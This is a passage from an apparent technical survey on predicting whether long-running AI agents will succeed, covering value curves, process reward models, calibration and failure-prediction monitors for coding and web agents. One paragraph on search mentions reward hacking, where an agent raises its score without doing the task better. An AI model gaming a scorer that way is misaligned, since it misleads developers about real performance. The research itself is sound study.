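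These results do not give a general reversal rate. By definition, 20% of runs with a value of 0.8 fail, but a sample of failures cannot show how often runs reach 0.8, or how often a signal that takes less compute looks good in a run that is about to fail. Measuring those rates would require curves for successful runs too, and for both easy and hard tasks.

### First mistakes that cost nothing

The usual way to find out where a run went wrong is to read it and mark the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators did this for 2,518 runs. They counted a step as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on the step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is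 chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The best of six frontier models found the marked step in only 26.8% of the software runs. In 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent still solved the task.

Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions to four OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. They then measured the value just before and after each step a model had marked.

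| | Qwen3.6-27B runs | Qwen3.5-9B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the four models | 162 | 217 |
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 88 |
| On the largest drop | 7 | 14 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 72 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 43 |
| No measured drop at the marked step | 107 (66%) | 136 (63%) |
| Drop of 0.2 or more at the marked step | 9 | 12 |

Across both agents, the value did not fall at 64% of the marked steps. This percentage is imprecise because, with 16 continuations on each side, the difference between two values has a standard error of up to 0.18, so many small drops would go unnoticed. Some labels also came so late that the value was already close to zero and could barely fall further. Large drops are easier to detect, so it is better evidence that only 21 of the 379 labels had one.

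A marked step can also be a real mistake without lowering V, because V compares each step with what this agent usually does from the same point. If the agent makes the same error in nearly every continuation, its chances of success are already low before the error and barely change after it. Marking that step may correctly identify a weakness of the agent, but it does little to explain why this run failed when others succeeded.

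The four models named the exact step of the largest drop in 7 of 188 answers, or 4%. Missing it is a smaller fault, because the measurements do not locate that step reliably either. When the researchers simulated repeating their procedure on the Qwen3.6-27B curves, the procedure picked the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem for using such labels to judge runs. The researchers mixed in ten successful runs of each agent without telling the models. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs by Qwen3.6-27B and in all ten by Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked mistakes in only three or four runs of each set, but they marked none in about a quarter of Qwen3.6-27B's failed runs.

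A human software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successes by Qwen3.6-27B. The engineer flagged one success and Claude flagged none, so both were much better at not flagging successful runs. They were not much better at finding the loss, since two of the engineer's 23 labels and one of Claude's 19 fell on the largest drop.

The models often mark the step where a wrong idea becomes visible. In a run on Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, the agent decided at step 24 that a security change in Python explained a proxy bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. The success rate of resumed runs fell from 6 of 16 to 2 of 24. GPT-5.5 and o3 both marked step 35, where the agent applied the resulting fix, six steps after the point of no return. The two GPT-6 models marked step 24, which is nearly right, but they also readily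 find mistakes in successful runs, so their marks are hard to use.

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents a more mechanical way to find the first unrecoverable step. Its tool, AgentRx, turns tool descriptions and company policies into rules, then checks the recorded run for violations. This should make the reasons for a label easier to inspect. But whether the agent could have recovered is still a judgement unless someone resumes the run from that step to test it.

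### Starting again, or changing one step

If the value of a run falls below what a fresh attempt would offer, starting again is the better choice. Shen and colleagues compare V(h_t) with

R(x, B − t) = Pr[a fresh run of task x succeeds within B − t steps]

and restart once R exceeds V by at least 0.10. On the recorded Qwen3.6-27B runs, this rule raises the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. The calculation assumes that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded, because no successful run has a curve. The 0.57 is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a forecast. For Qwen3.5-9B the same calculation gives a rise from 0.45 to 0.50.

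The researchers also ran eight real restarts for each of the 30 Qwen3.6-27B runs in which the rule called for one. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. However, 13 of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where restarting cannot help because it is just another attempt at the same task. The rule called for a restart there only because two noisy estimates of the same pass rate differed. Splitting the published results shows no gain from restarting in these 13 cases (26% against 27% for continuing) and a large gain in the other 17 (49% against 25%).

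One of the 17 was a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The run's value fell from about 0.65 to zero at step 19, but all four models had marked no mistake in it. When the researchers restarted it, seven of eight fresh runs succeeded. Restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, because it would have abandoned many good runs and often restarted the bad ones too late.

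*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether a different action would have saved a run. It restores the state before a chosen step, substitutes another action and lets the same agent continue five times. As a control, it also replays the original action and continues five times, because a failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction. In the Django run above, continuations from step 7 succeeded 38% of the time with no change. *ReplayRCA* therefore measures the benefit of the new action as the difference between the two success rates.

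### The price of a curve

The 107 curves took 36,296 continuations, about as many as the runs in 73 passes through SWE-bench Verified, although a continuation is shorter than a full run. A frontier model's run on these tasks costs roughly $1.50 to $2, so a single curve, which took about 339 continuations on average, could cost several hundred dollars. About 55 of the continuations per curve served only to test the models' labels. Without those and the 32-continuation check, a curve takes 147 continuations, but the procedure then picks the right step only 16% of the time.

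Estimating the value at one chosen step takes much less compute, and developers do this with small batches of continuations to make training labels for process reward models. The method still requires restoring the environment exactly, which was impossible for about a quarter of these coding runs and would be harder still for an agent that sends real emails or works on live websites.

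## Process reward models and learned value estimates

A learned scorer replaces hundreds of continuations with one prediction. It takes a partial run, or just the latest step, and returns a number. The number's meaning depends on how the developers made the training labels, and some common labels don't measure the chance of success. Scorers that are good at picking the best of several runs can still badly overstate any one run's chance of success.

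Some systems called process reward models write advice instead of returning a probability. The one in *When Agents go Astray* monitors a coding agent for known faults, such as repeating the same steps. Its advice raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 40.0% to 50.6%, but it isn't an estimate of how the run is likely to end.

### Labels from people and from continuations

Process reward models were first developed for mathematics. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe how annotators built PRM800K, an influential set of labels. They read solutions written by a language model and marked each step as valid or invalid, stopping at the first error. A scorer trained on these labels gives each step a number q between 0 and 1, and training reduces the loss

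loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

where y is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. A score of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the step is valid and 1.61 if it isn't. Over many similar steps, the average loss is lowest when q equals the share of them with label 1. The scorer therefore learns to estimate whatever the label measures, which here is the chance that an annotator would accept the step. The first line of a very hard proof may be perfectly valid even if the model almost never finishes the proof.

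Stopping at the first error also misses later recoveries. Gan and colleagues instead estimate, for each step, the chance α that it breaks valid reasoning and the chance β that it repairs invalid reasoning. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β. With p = 0.7, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.78. This is the probability that the reasoning so far is valid, not V, the probability that the agent will succeed.

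A "valid" step is hard to define for agents, because a web agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, and a coding agent often has several reasonable next actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore trains an agent's stated confidence at each step to match V, the chance of eventual success.

Math-Shepherd, another system for mathematics, replaced the annotators with continuations. It resumes a solution from each step and checks whether the model can still reach the right answer. This gets closer to V, but the result depends heavily on how developers turn the continuations into a label. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) tests a version that runs 16 continuations and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds. A step then gets the label 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)^16.

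| True chance of success | Chance that the step gets label 1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

A scorer that fits these labels perfectly would give a score of 0.81 to a partial run with a 10% chance of success. Labeling each partial run with the share of its continuations that succeed would remove this distortion without requiring more continuations.

The cheapest approach is to label every step with the final result of its run. A single label then says little about V, since a promising run may fail by bad luck, but the labels are right on average. If a scorer gives f to a partial run, its expected squared error is

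E[(f − Y)²] = (f − V)² + V(1 − V)

where Y is the final result, 1 or 0. The second part doesn't depend on f, so the error is smallest when f = V. The average squared error is called the Brier score, and Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use it to compare predictions at each point in a run. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so any predictor above that is worse than useless as a source of probabilities.

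### Learning from the next prediction

Much can happen between an early step and the final result, so the result is a noisy label for that step. Temporal-difference learning, an old technique from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also uses the scorer's own later predictions as labels. If a run's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after one more step, training lowers the earlier score, because the later prediction is based on more of the run.

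AgentPRM combines temporal-difference learning with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the later changes in the score and gives distant ones less weight. Let M_t be the score after step t, with the final result taking the place of the score at the last step. Leaving out an optional discount on later rewards, the update is

δ_t = M_t − M_{t−1}

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

target for step t = M_{t−1} + A_t

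Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Suppose a run's score is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after step 1 and 0.4 after step 2, and the run succeeds at step 3, which gives a final result of 1. The three changes are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. The target for step 1 is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.6 = 0.95, and the target for step 2 is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.97. Training therefore raises both scores. With λ = 1, both targets would equal the final result.

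Rearranging the sum shows that the final result has a weight of λ^(T−t) in the target for step t of a T-step run. For the first step, that weight is 77% in a six-step run but 2% in a 75-step coding run. In the longer run, nearly all of the first step's target therefore comes from the scorer's own predictions, and information about the outcome reaches the early steps only over many rounds of training. Xi and colleagues capped their agent tasks at 6 or 20 rounds, so they did not test how well this works on long coding runs.

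Training the scorer minimizes two errors at once. The "promise" term compares the score M_t with its target, and the "progress" term compares the change M_t − M_{t−1} with the change in the targets. The progress term was added because agents sometimes have to take a detour, such as visiting a login page before posting a comment, and the scorer should learn how consecutive steps relate. Removing this term made the agents less successful. However, the progress term is zero if two consecutive scores are both 0.2 too high, so it helps to compare steps but doesn't correct overconfidence that they share.

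To test the scores, Xi and colleagues used them to guide a search that kept eight partial runs at a time and tried eight next actions from each. The agent was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and the tasks were online shopping (WebShop), moving objects in a grid world (BabyAI) and making items from Minecraft recipes (TextCraft). The table shows success rates for WebShop and TextCraft, and average reward out of 100 for BabyAI.

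| Training signal for the scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result, whole runs only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Final result, copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Any of 16 continuations succeeds | 70.5 | 88.3 | – |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The continuation labels took 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. Each test set had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the BabyAI differences in the lower three rows could easily be due to chance. The much larger gains on WebShop and TextCraft show that the scores guide a search well, which they could do even if a score of 0.7 didn't mean a 70% chance of success.

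Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured the probabilities directly, using robots. They trained an existing failure detector, which reads a robot model's internal activity, either on final results or with temporal-difference learning. The table covers tasks that were not in the detector's training data.

| Robot model and test | Brier score, final results | Brier score, temporal differences | AUROC, final results | AUROC, temporal differences |
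|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Training with temporal differences improved the Brier score in five of the six tests. AUROC rose in three and fell in three, so better probabilities did not always bring better ranking. Two of the detectors trained on final results had Brier scores above 0.25, worse than always predicting 50%. The same gains may not appear in language agents, whose runs vary much more.

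### A score left over from training

Developers usually finish a language model with reinforcement learning. They start from an earlier version, the reference, and limit how far the trained model can drift from it. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that comparing the two versions gives a score for each action without training a separate scorer. If a penalty of strength β discourages drift, the best possible policy is

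π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Here π*(a|s) and π_ref(a|s) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to action a in situation s. Q is the expected reward after taking the action and V the expected reward before it, both net of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − V(s) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Oh and colleagues call this difference the Progress Advantage. If the trained model gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is log 3 = 1.10, so training made the action more likely. The log-ratio is negative when training made the action less likely, as with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, which give −1.39. The method calculates the ratio for every token and combines the results into a score for the step or run.

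The formula is exact only if training reached its optimum and the reference is the true starting point. The reward is the one used in training, which may have little to do with the test for the current task. The formula also gives only a change in expected reward, not the agent's initial chance of success.

The sum of the scores over a run tends to climb in good and bad runs alike. This is because the log-ratio, averaged over the trained model's own choices, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how much they differ and is never negative. Averaging the scores over tokens removes the effect of length, but the result still isn't a probability.

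Oh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times and kept the run with the best score. In the table, "no sampling" means a single run in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Benchmark | Average of the eight runs | One run, no sampling | Run chosen by Progress Advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (tool calls) | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
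| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo (general tool use) | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |

The method was much better than random choice on WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single run without sampling did at least as well as the method, which used eight runs.

Progress Advantage also predicted success from finished τ²-bench runs, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.87 on the airline tasks and 0.66–0.72 on the retail ones, depending on the model. For three of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted retail success far better (0.85–0.90) just by reading the run. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and Oh and colleagues chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each application, which inflates the method's results. Progress Advantage still beat the other baselines when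 it used a single rule for all settings.

The right reference can be hard to find because developers rarely publish intermediate versions of their models. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Oh and colleagues trained the model themselves, so they knew the true reference. Using that reference, the method found a successful run among 128 attempts for every puzzle. Using a related public model instead, it was only 4.1 percentage points better than random choice.

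### Rubrics written from finished runs

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, have a language model mark partial coding runs against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the task and the current stage of work. They call the result the Contextual Early Reward. If criterion k has weight w_k and the judge gives the partial run a mark of r_k, then

score = (w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

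Suppose the criteria are finding the cause of the bug (weight 5), running the existing tests (weight 2) and searching efficiently (weight 1). A run with marks of 0.8, 0 and 1 scores 5/8, or 0.63, and a run with marks of 0.2, 1 and 1 scores 0.50. Swapping the first two weights changes the scores to 0.33 and 0.80, which reverses their order. When Yao and colleagues prepared rubrics for training an agent, adjusting the weights alone raised agreement with the tests from 66.4% to 72.9% of held-out pairs of runs.

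Lessons from finished runs with known results help the system write better criteria for the judge. When the judge has ranked a group of these runs worse than chance, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a lesson about which evidence to trust, and the system keeps the lesson only if it improves the judge's ranking. For a new task, the system retrieves lessons from related tasks, compares several partial runs and writes a rubric for them. On one Django task, the rubric rewarded an agent for using each failed experiment to rule out a possible cause, which a general criterion such as "searches efficiently" would have missed.

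The table shows how often the run selected from eight candidates solved its SWE-bench Verified task. It includes two trained scorers. OpenHands Critic was trained on coding runs with temporal-difference learning, and SWE-RM (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) judges finished runs.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands Critic after 20 steps | 57.8% | 64.2% |
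| SWE-RM, finished runs | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Best other rubric, finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Contextual Early Reward, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Contextual Early Reward, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | 76.2% | 78.6% |

With Nemotron, judging runs after 20 steps beat the best method that used whole runs, with 85% fewer tokens. Some of the gain may come from selecting which runs to continue, since the method drops those whose score falls.

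Yao and colleagues test the score by how useful it is for selection and training, because V can't be observed directly and each finished run shows only one success or failure. They don't require the score to equal V. If every score in a group is too high by the same amount, comparisons within the group are unaffected, and selection depends only on the order of the scores.

During training, the scores agreed with the tests on 60.9% of pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. Even perfect values would not agree on every such pair. If two partial runs have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and exactly one succeeds, the run with the higher value is the successful one only 69% of the time (0.36 / 0.52).

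### Choosing well with the wrong probabilities

A scorer's success at picking the best run is weak evidence that it is well calibrated. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their scorer on different mixes of successful and failed runs, then had each version pick the best of 32 Qwen3-Coder-Max runs for every SWE-bench Verified task. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated and observed success rates.

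| Successes to failures in training | AUROC | Calibration error | Solved by the chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

When used for selection, the first and last versions differ by two tasks out of 500, but the last version's calibration error is more than four times as large. Both versions were scoring finished runs, where the result is already fixed. A mid-run score also has to account for what the agent might still do.

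In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared process reward models' scores for partial solutions to mathematics problems with how often continuations of those solutions succeeded. The scores were usually too high. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, using one of the models to pick the best of 64 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B raised accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%. When the researchers instead used the same model's scores to decide how many solutions to generate, accuracy barely changed, at 22.8%.

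The second job depends on the size of the probability. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a model that succeeds with probability p needs about log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. The scorer's estimates led to an average of 1.04 attempts, so they must have been 99% or higher for nearly every problem. After Park and colleagues retrained the scorer's output layer on measured success rates and used a cautious low estimate, the average rose to 64% of the full 64 attempts, and accuracy rose to 46.2%. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) corrects scores with a different statistical method and also finds large improvements when the scorer already ranks solutions reliably.

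To judge predictions over a whole run, Raghu and colleagues score the forecast at every step and add up the results:

TPS = w_1S(F_1, Y) + … + w_TS(F_T, Y)

F_t is the forecast after step t, Y is the final result, and the weights w_t are positive and fixed in advance. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probability gives the best expected score. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. Higher scores are better, and forecasting V at every step gives the best expected total. The default weights favour early steps, and for a three-step run they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If that run fails, forecasts of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 score −0.53 under the logarithmic rule, while three forecasts of 0.9 score −2.30.

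Scoring only the average of the forecasts can reward exaggeration. Suppose V, the probability of success, is 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. Honest forecasts average 0.65, which has an expected squared error of 0.183 given the probability of 0.8 after the second step. Forecasting 1.0 at the second step raises the average to 0.75 and cuts the error to 0.163, even though that forecast is too high.

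Raghu and colleagues applied their score to the confidence that Gemma 4 31B stated during 201 runs on τ²-bench. The model nearly always said 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling these figures to fit the observed success rates changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the trajectory score by 5.67 nats (units of natural logarithm). The penalty for a 95% forecast is at most 3.0 nats, so most of the improvement must have come from runs that failed after the model had said 100%. Once rescaled, the forecasts beat a constant forecast of the average success rate by just 0.008 nats, which means the model's confidence carried almost no information about which runs would succeed.

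### Scoring another agent's runs

V depends on the agent, but a process reward model's input usually doesn't identify which model will continue the work. In experiments by Park and colleagues on MATH500, the same scorer's calibration error ranged from 0.10 for solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.28 for those by Llama-3.2-1B.

Ranking can also fail to transfer. In tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenHands Critic did no better than random choice after 20 steps for either agent. They suspect that it is sensitive to changes of model and scaffold. The lessons behind their own rubrics were also partly model-specific. On 100 tasks, Nemotron solved one or two more with lessons from Qwen3.6-27B's runs than with its own, which could be chance, but Qwen solved five to seven fewer with Nemotron's lessons.

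Progress Advantage transferred better in a small test. Oh and colleagues used the two versions of Gemma4-4B to score airline runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Scoring each model's runs with its own two versions gave 0.72 and 0.74. The method could therefore rank a closed model's runs without its token probabilities, but the test's 50 tasks are too few to confirm this.

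### Higher scores without better results

Choosing from more runs can make the chosen run worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failed run that the scorer badly overrates. In tests by Yao and colleagues, going from four Nemotron candidates to eight raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 73.0% to 76.2%. But the success rate of the runs OpenHands Critic chose after 40 steps fell from 60.4% to 58.4%, and it also fell at 60 and 80 steps. Shum and colleagues saw the same decline with some scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs.

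A search gives the agent even more chances to find the scorer's mistakes. Xi and colleagues widened their WebShop search from two partial runs with two actions each to eight partial runs with eight actions each. With a scorer trained only on whole runs, Qwen2.5-0.5B's success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0%. They mention reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task better, as a possible cause of such declines. Another possible cause is that this scorer was not trained to judge unfinished runs.

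Training an agent on the scores puts even more pressure on the scorer than using them for selection. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training worked with the first scorer but collapsed with the second. The second scorer's calibration error was three times as large and its AUROC was 0.095 lower, so it is unclear from this comparison which weakness caused the collapse.

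Training an agent to optimise a mid-run score can also raise its success rate. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rubric scores from the first 40 steps of each run, which raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 44.5% to 51.6%. Training on the test results of full runs instead gave 49.7%. The rubric method used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting the earlier runs needed to write the rubrics. The 1.9-point advantage is uncertain because the reported error ranges don't cover variation between training runs.

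### How often a perfect estimate is reversed

Even with a perfect estimate, some runs will reach a high value and then fail. The true value is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one, and this limits how often such reversals can happen.

Suppose an agent's success rate is V0, and let R be the share of its runs whose value ever reaches v. Every successful run is among them, because its value ends at 1. When a run first reaches v, its chance of success is at least v, so at least vR of all runs succeed:

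V0 ≥ vR, and therefore R ≤ V0/v

The runs that reach v and then fail make up R − V0 of the total, which is at most V0(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the share of runs that fail, 1 − V0, gives

share of failing runs that ever reach v ≤ V0(1 − v) / (v(1 − V0))

| Success rate V0 | Failing runs that ever reach 0.9, at most | Failing runs that ever reach 0.95, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% | 5% |
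| 80% | 44% | 21% |

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, nearly half of its failed runs could at some point have had a true 90% chance of success. The limit also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where V0 is the average success rate. By the same argument, if half of all runs succeed, at most 11% of the successful ones can ever have fallen to a value of 0.1.

If a value estimator is calibrated, at most a fraction 1 − v of the runs that reach an estimated success probability of v will fail, whatever the overall success rate. In the replayed coding runs described earlier, 32% of those that passed the agent's own tests went on to fail. An estimator that gave every run that passed those tests a 90% chance of success at that point would have been overconfident.

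If there are more reversals than the limit allows, the estimates were too high when they first reached v. This can happen even if the estimator is calibrated at each step taken separately. For example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the estimator takes a fresh, independent reading at every step. Each time, it gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of the runs that will succeed and 10% of those that will fail, and 0.1 to the rest. At any given step, 90% of the runs scored 0.9 succeed. But over ten steps, 65% of the failing runs get a 0.9 at least once, and only 61% of all runs that ever get one succeed. This happens because the estimator ignores its earlier readings. An evaluator who acts the first time a score crosses a threshold should therefore check calibration at that first crossing.

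The martingale property also provides a way to test value estimates before any run has finished. The true value, averaged over all runs, stays the same from step to step. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate during its SWE-bench Pro runs fell at each check, so at least two of the three averages had to be wrong.

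## Monitors trained to predict failure from a partial run

A monitor combines a value estimate with an alarm rule, which sets how bad the estimate must be to stop the run. Monitors differ mainly in their input, which can be the agent's token probabilities, its internal activations, the text of its recent steps, other runs of the same task, or the agent's own forecast. A good monitor for coding agents currently has a recall (the share of failing runs it flags) of 23–35% if it is allowed to stop about 5% of successful runs.

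Nearly all published accuracy figures pool runs from many tasks, so they partly reflect how hard each task is.

### Token probabilities, length and repetition

The monitor that needs the least computation uses numbers that the agent's model already produces. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) use such a monitor to save energy on laptops that run agents locally. For each step, the monitor records the ten lowest probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous step. The overlap is the length of the longest token sequence that both steps share, divided by the length of the earlier step. Low probabilities suggest that the model was unsure, and a high overlap suggests that it is repeating itself.

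Boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, learn to predict success from these numbers. Each combination of agent, benchmark and step has its own classifier. The classifier checks the run once, after a fixed step, and stops it if the predicted chance of success is too low. Otherwise, the run continues to its end.

The agents attempted each task once, so the results compare runs of different tasks. For agents built on Qwen3-30B models, AUROC was 0.6–0.7 in the first few steps of web questions and the first ten steps of SWE-bench Verified. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several web pages, a check after step 5 that stopped runs predicted to fail cut wasted energy by 22% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 61%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same kind of check cut wasted energy by up to 18–19% and stopped fewer than 5% of the successful runs. Because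 that agent solved 18.8% of the tasks, those stopped runs were less than 1% of all tasks.

Wasted energy here means energy spent on runs that end in failure, including runs that fail only because the monitor stopped them. When a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, the energy already spent on it counts as wasted, so a monitor that stops too many runs can increase total wasted energy.

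### Hidden activations

A model's activations, the intermediate results it computes before producing token probabilities, may hold more information about a run than the probabilities do. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) read activations from one layer of the agent's model at the last token of each action. Their monitor is a logistic regression, which converts a sum of the activations, each multiplied by a learned weight, into a probability of failure. It has separate weights for each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action and the environment's reply.

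Three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, each made 800 runs in TextCraft and 800 in WebShop. The monitor scored only runs of tasks it had not trained on, but the accuracy figures compare runs across different tasks, so they can partly reflect task difficulty. In TextCraft, AUROC was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B after a single action. The monitor has little of the run to read at that point, so much of this accuracy probably comes from judging how hard the task is. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, and this rise is more likely to reflect what the agent did in between.

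Each of the monitor's six checks can wrongly stop a run that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore limit the share of successful runs that all six checks together may stop, and search for the best way to divide that allowance among them. Each check can let through one of six percentages of successful runs, between 85% and 100%, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They set the thresholds on one group of tasks, then use a second group to pick the combination that saves the most tokens while staying two percentage points inside the limit. They test the monitor on the remaining 60% of tasks.

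The individual thresholds are cautious. Suppose a check must let through at least 95% of successful runs, with 95% confidence. If none of n successful runs scores above the threshold, the lower confidence limit on the share let through is 0.05^(1/n), which reaches 0.95 at n = 59. A check can't stop any runs if its threshold is set using fewer than 59 successes, and it takes 93 before the threshold can be low enough to stop one of them.

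The paper states its limits in terms of recall, the share of successful runs that are not stopped early. The table gives these limits as false-positive rates, along with the share of generated tokens saved.

| Environment and agent | Six checks, 10% limit | Six checks, 5% limit | Best single check, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
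| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 3.8% |

These are averages over 20 random divisions of the tasks, and the savings at the 5% limit had standard deviations of 7 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the activations with token probabilities, output length and a count of error messages, the saving for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop fell from about 42% to 10%. Adding those measures to the activations brought no further gain.

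The average false-positive rate stayed close to its target, but an evaluator gets only one split of the tasks. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the monitor exceeded its false-positive limit in up to 4 of the 20 splits, and in up to 12 without the two-point margin. To guarantee a limit, an evaluator has to test the finished monitor on fresh runs. The monitor must stop none of 149 successful runs to certify a false-positive rate below 2%, and none of 299 to certify a rate below 1%. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time needs about 1,500 runs to produce 299 successes.

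The savings shrink when successes are rare. In ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 runs, and the monitor saved 10.7% of tokens at the 5% limit. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106, and the monitor saved 2.4%. The monitor's AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B in ALFWorld was 0.815. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead in a closely related set-up, and at least 0.939 after removing everything in the activations that varies linearly with the step number. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.815, because a prediction made three steps before a failure may come too late to save many tokens.

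### The text of recent steps

Most closed models don't give users access to activations or full token probabilities. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FailFast, a monitor that needs only the text of the run. FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to add less than 1% to the computation. It reads the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

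The training runs come from Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent with a 100-step limit, the same set-up Shen and colleagues used for their value curves. The agent attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eleven times. The researchers split the tasks into 350 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, keeping all runs of a task in the same group.

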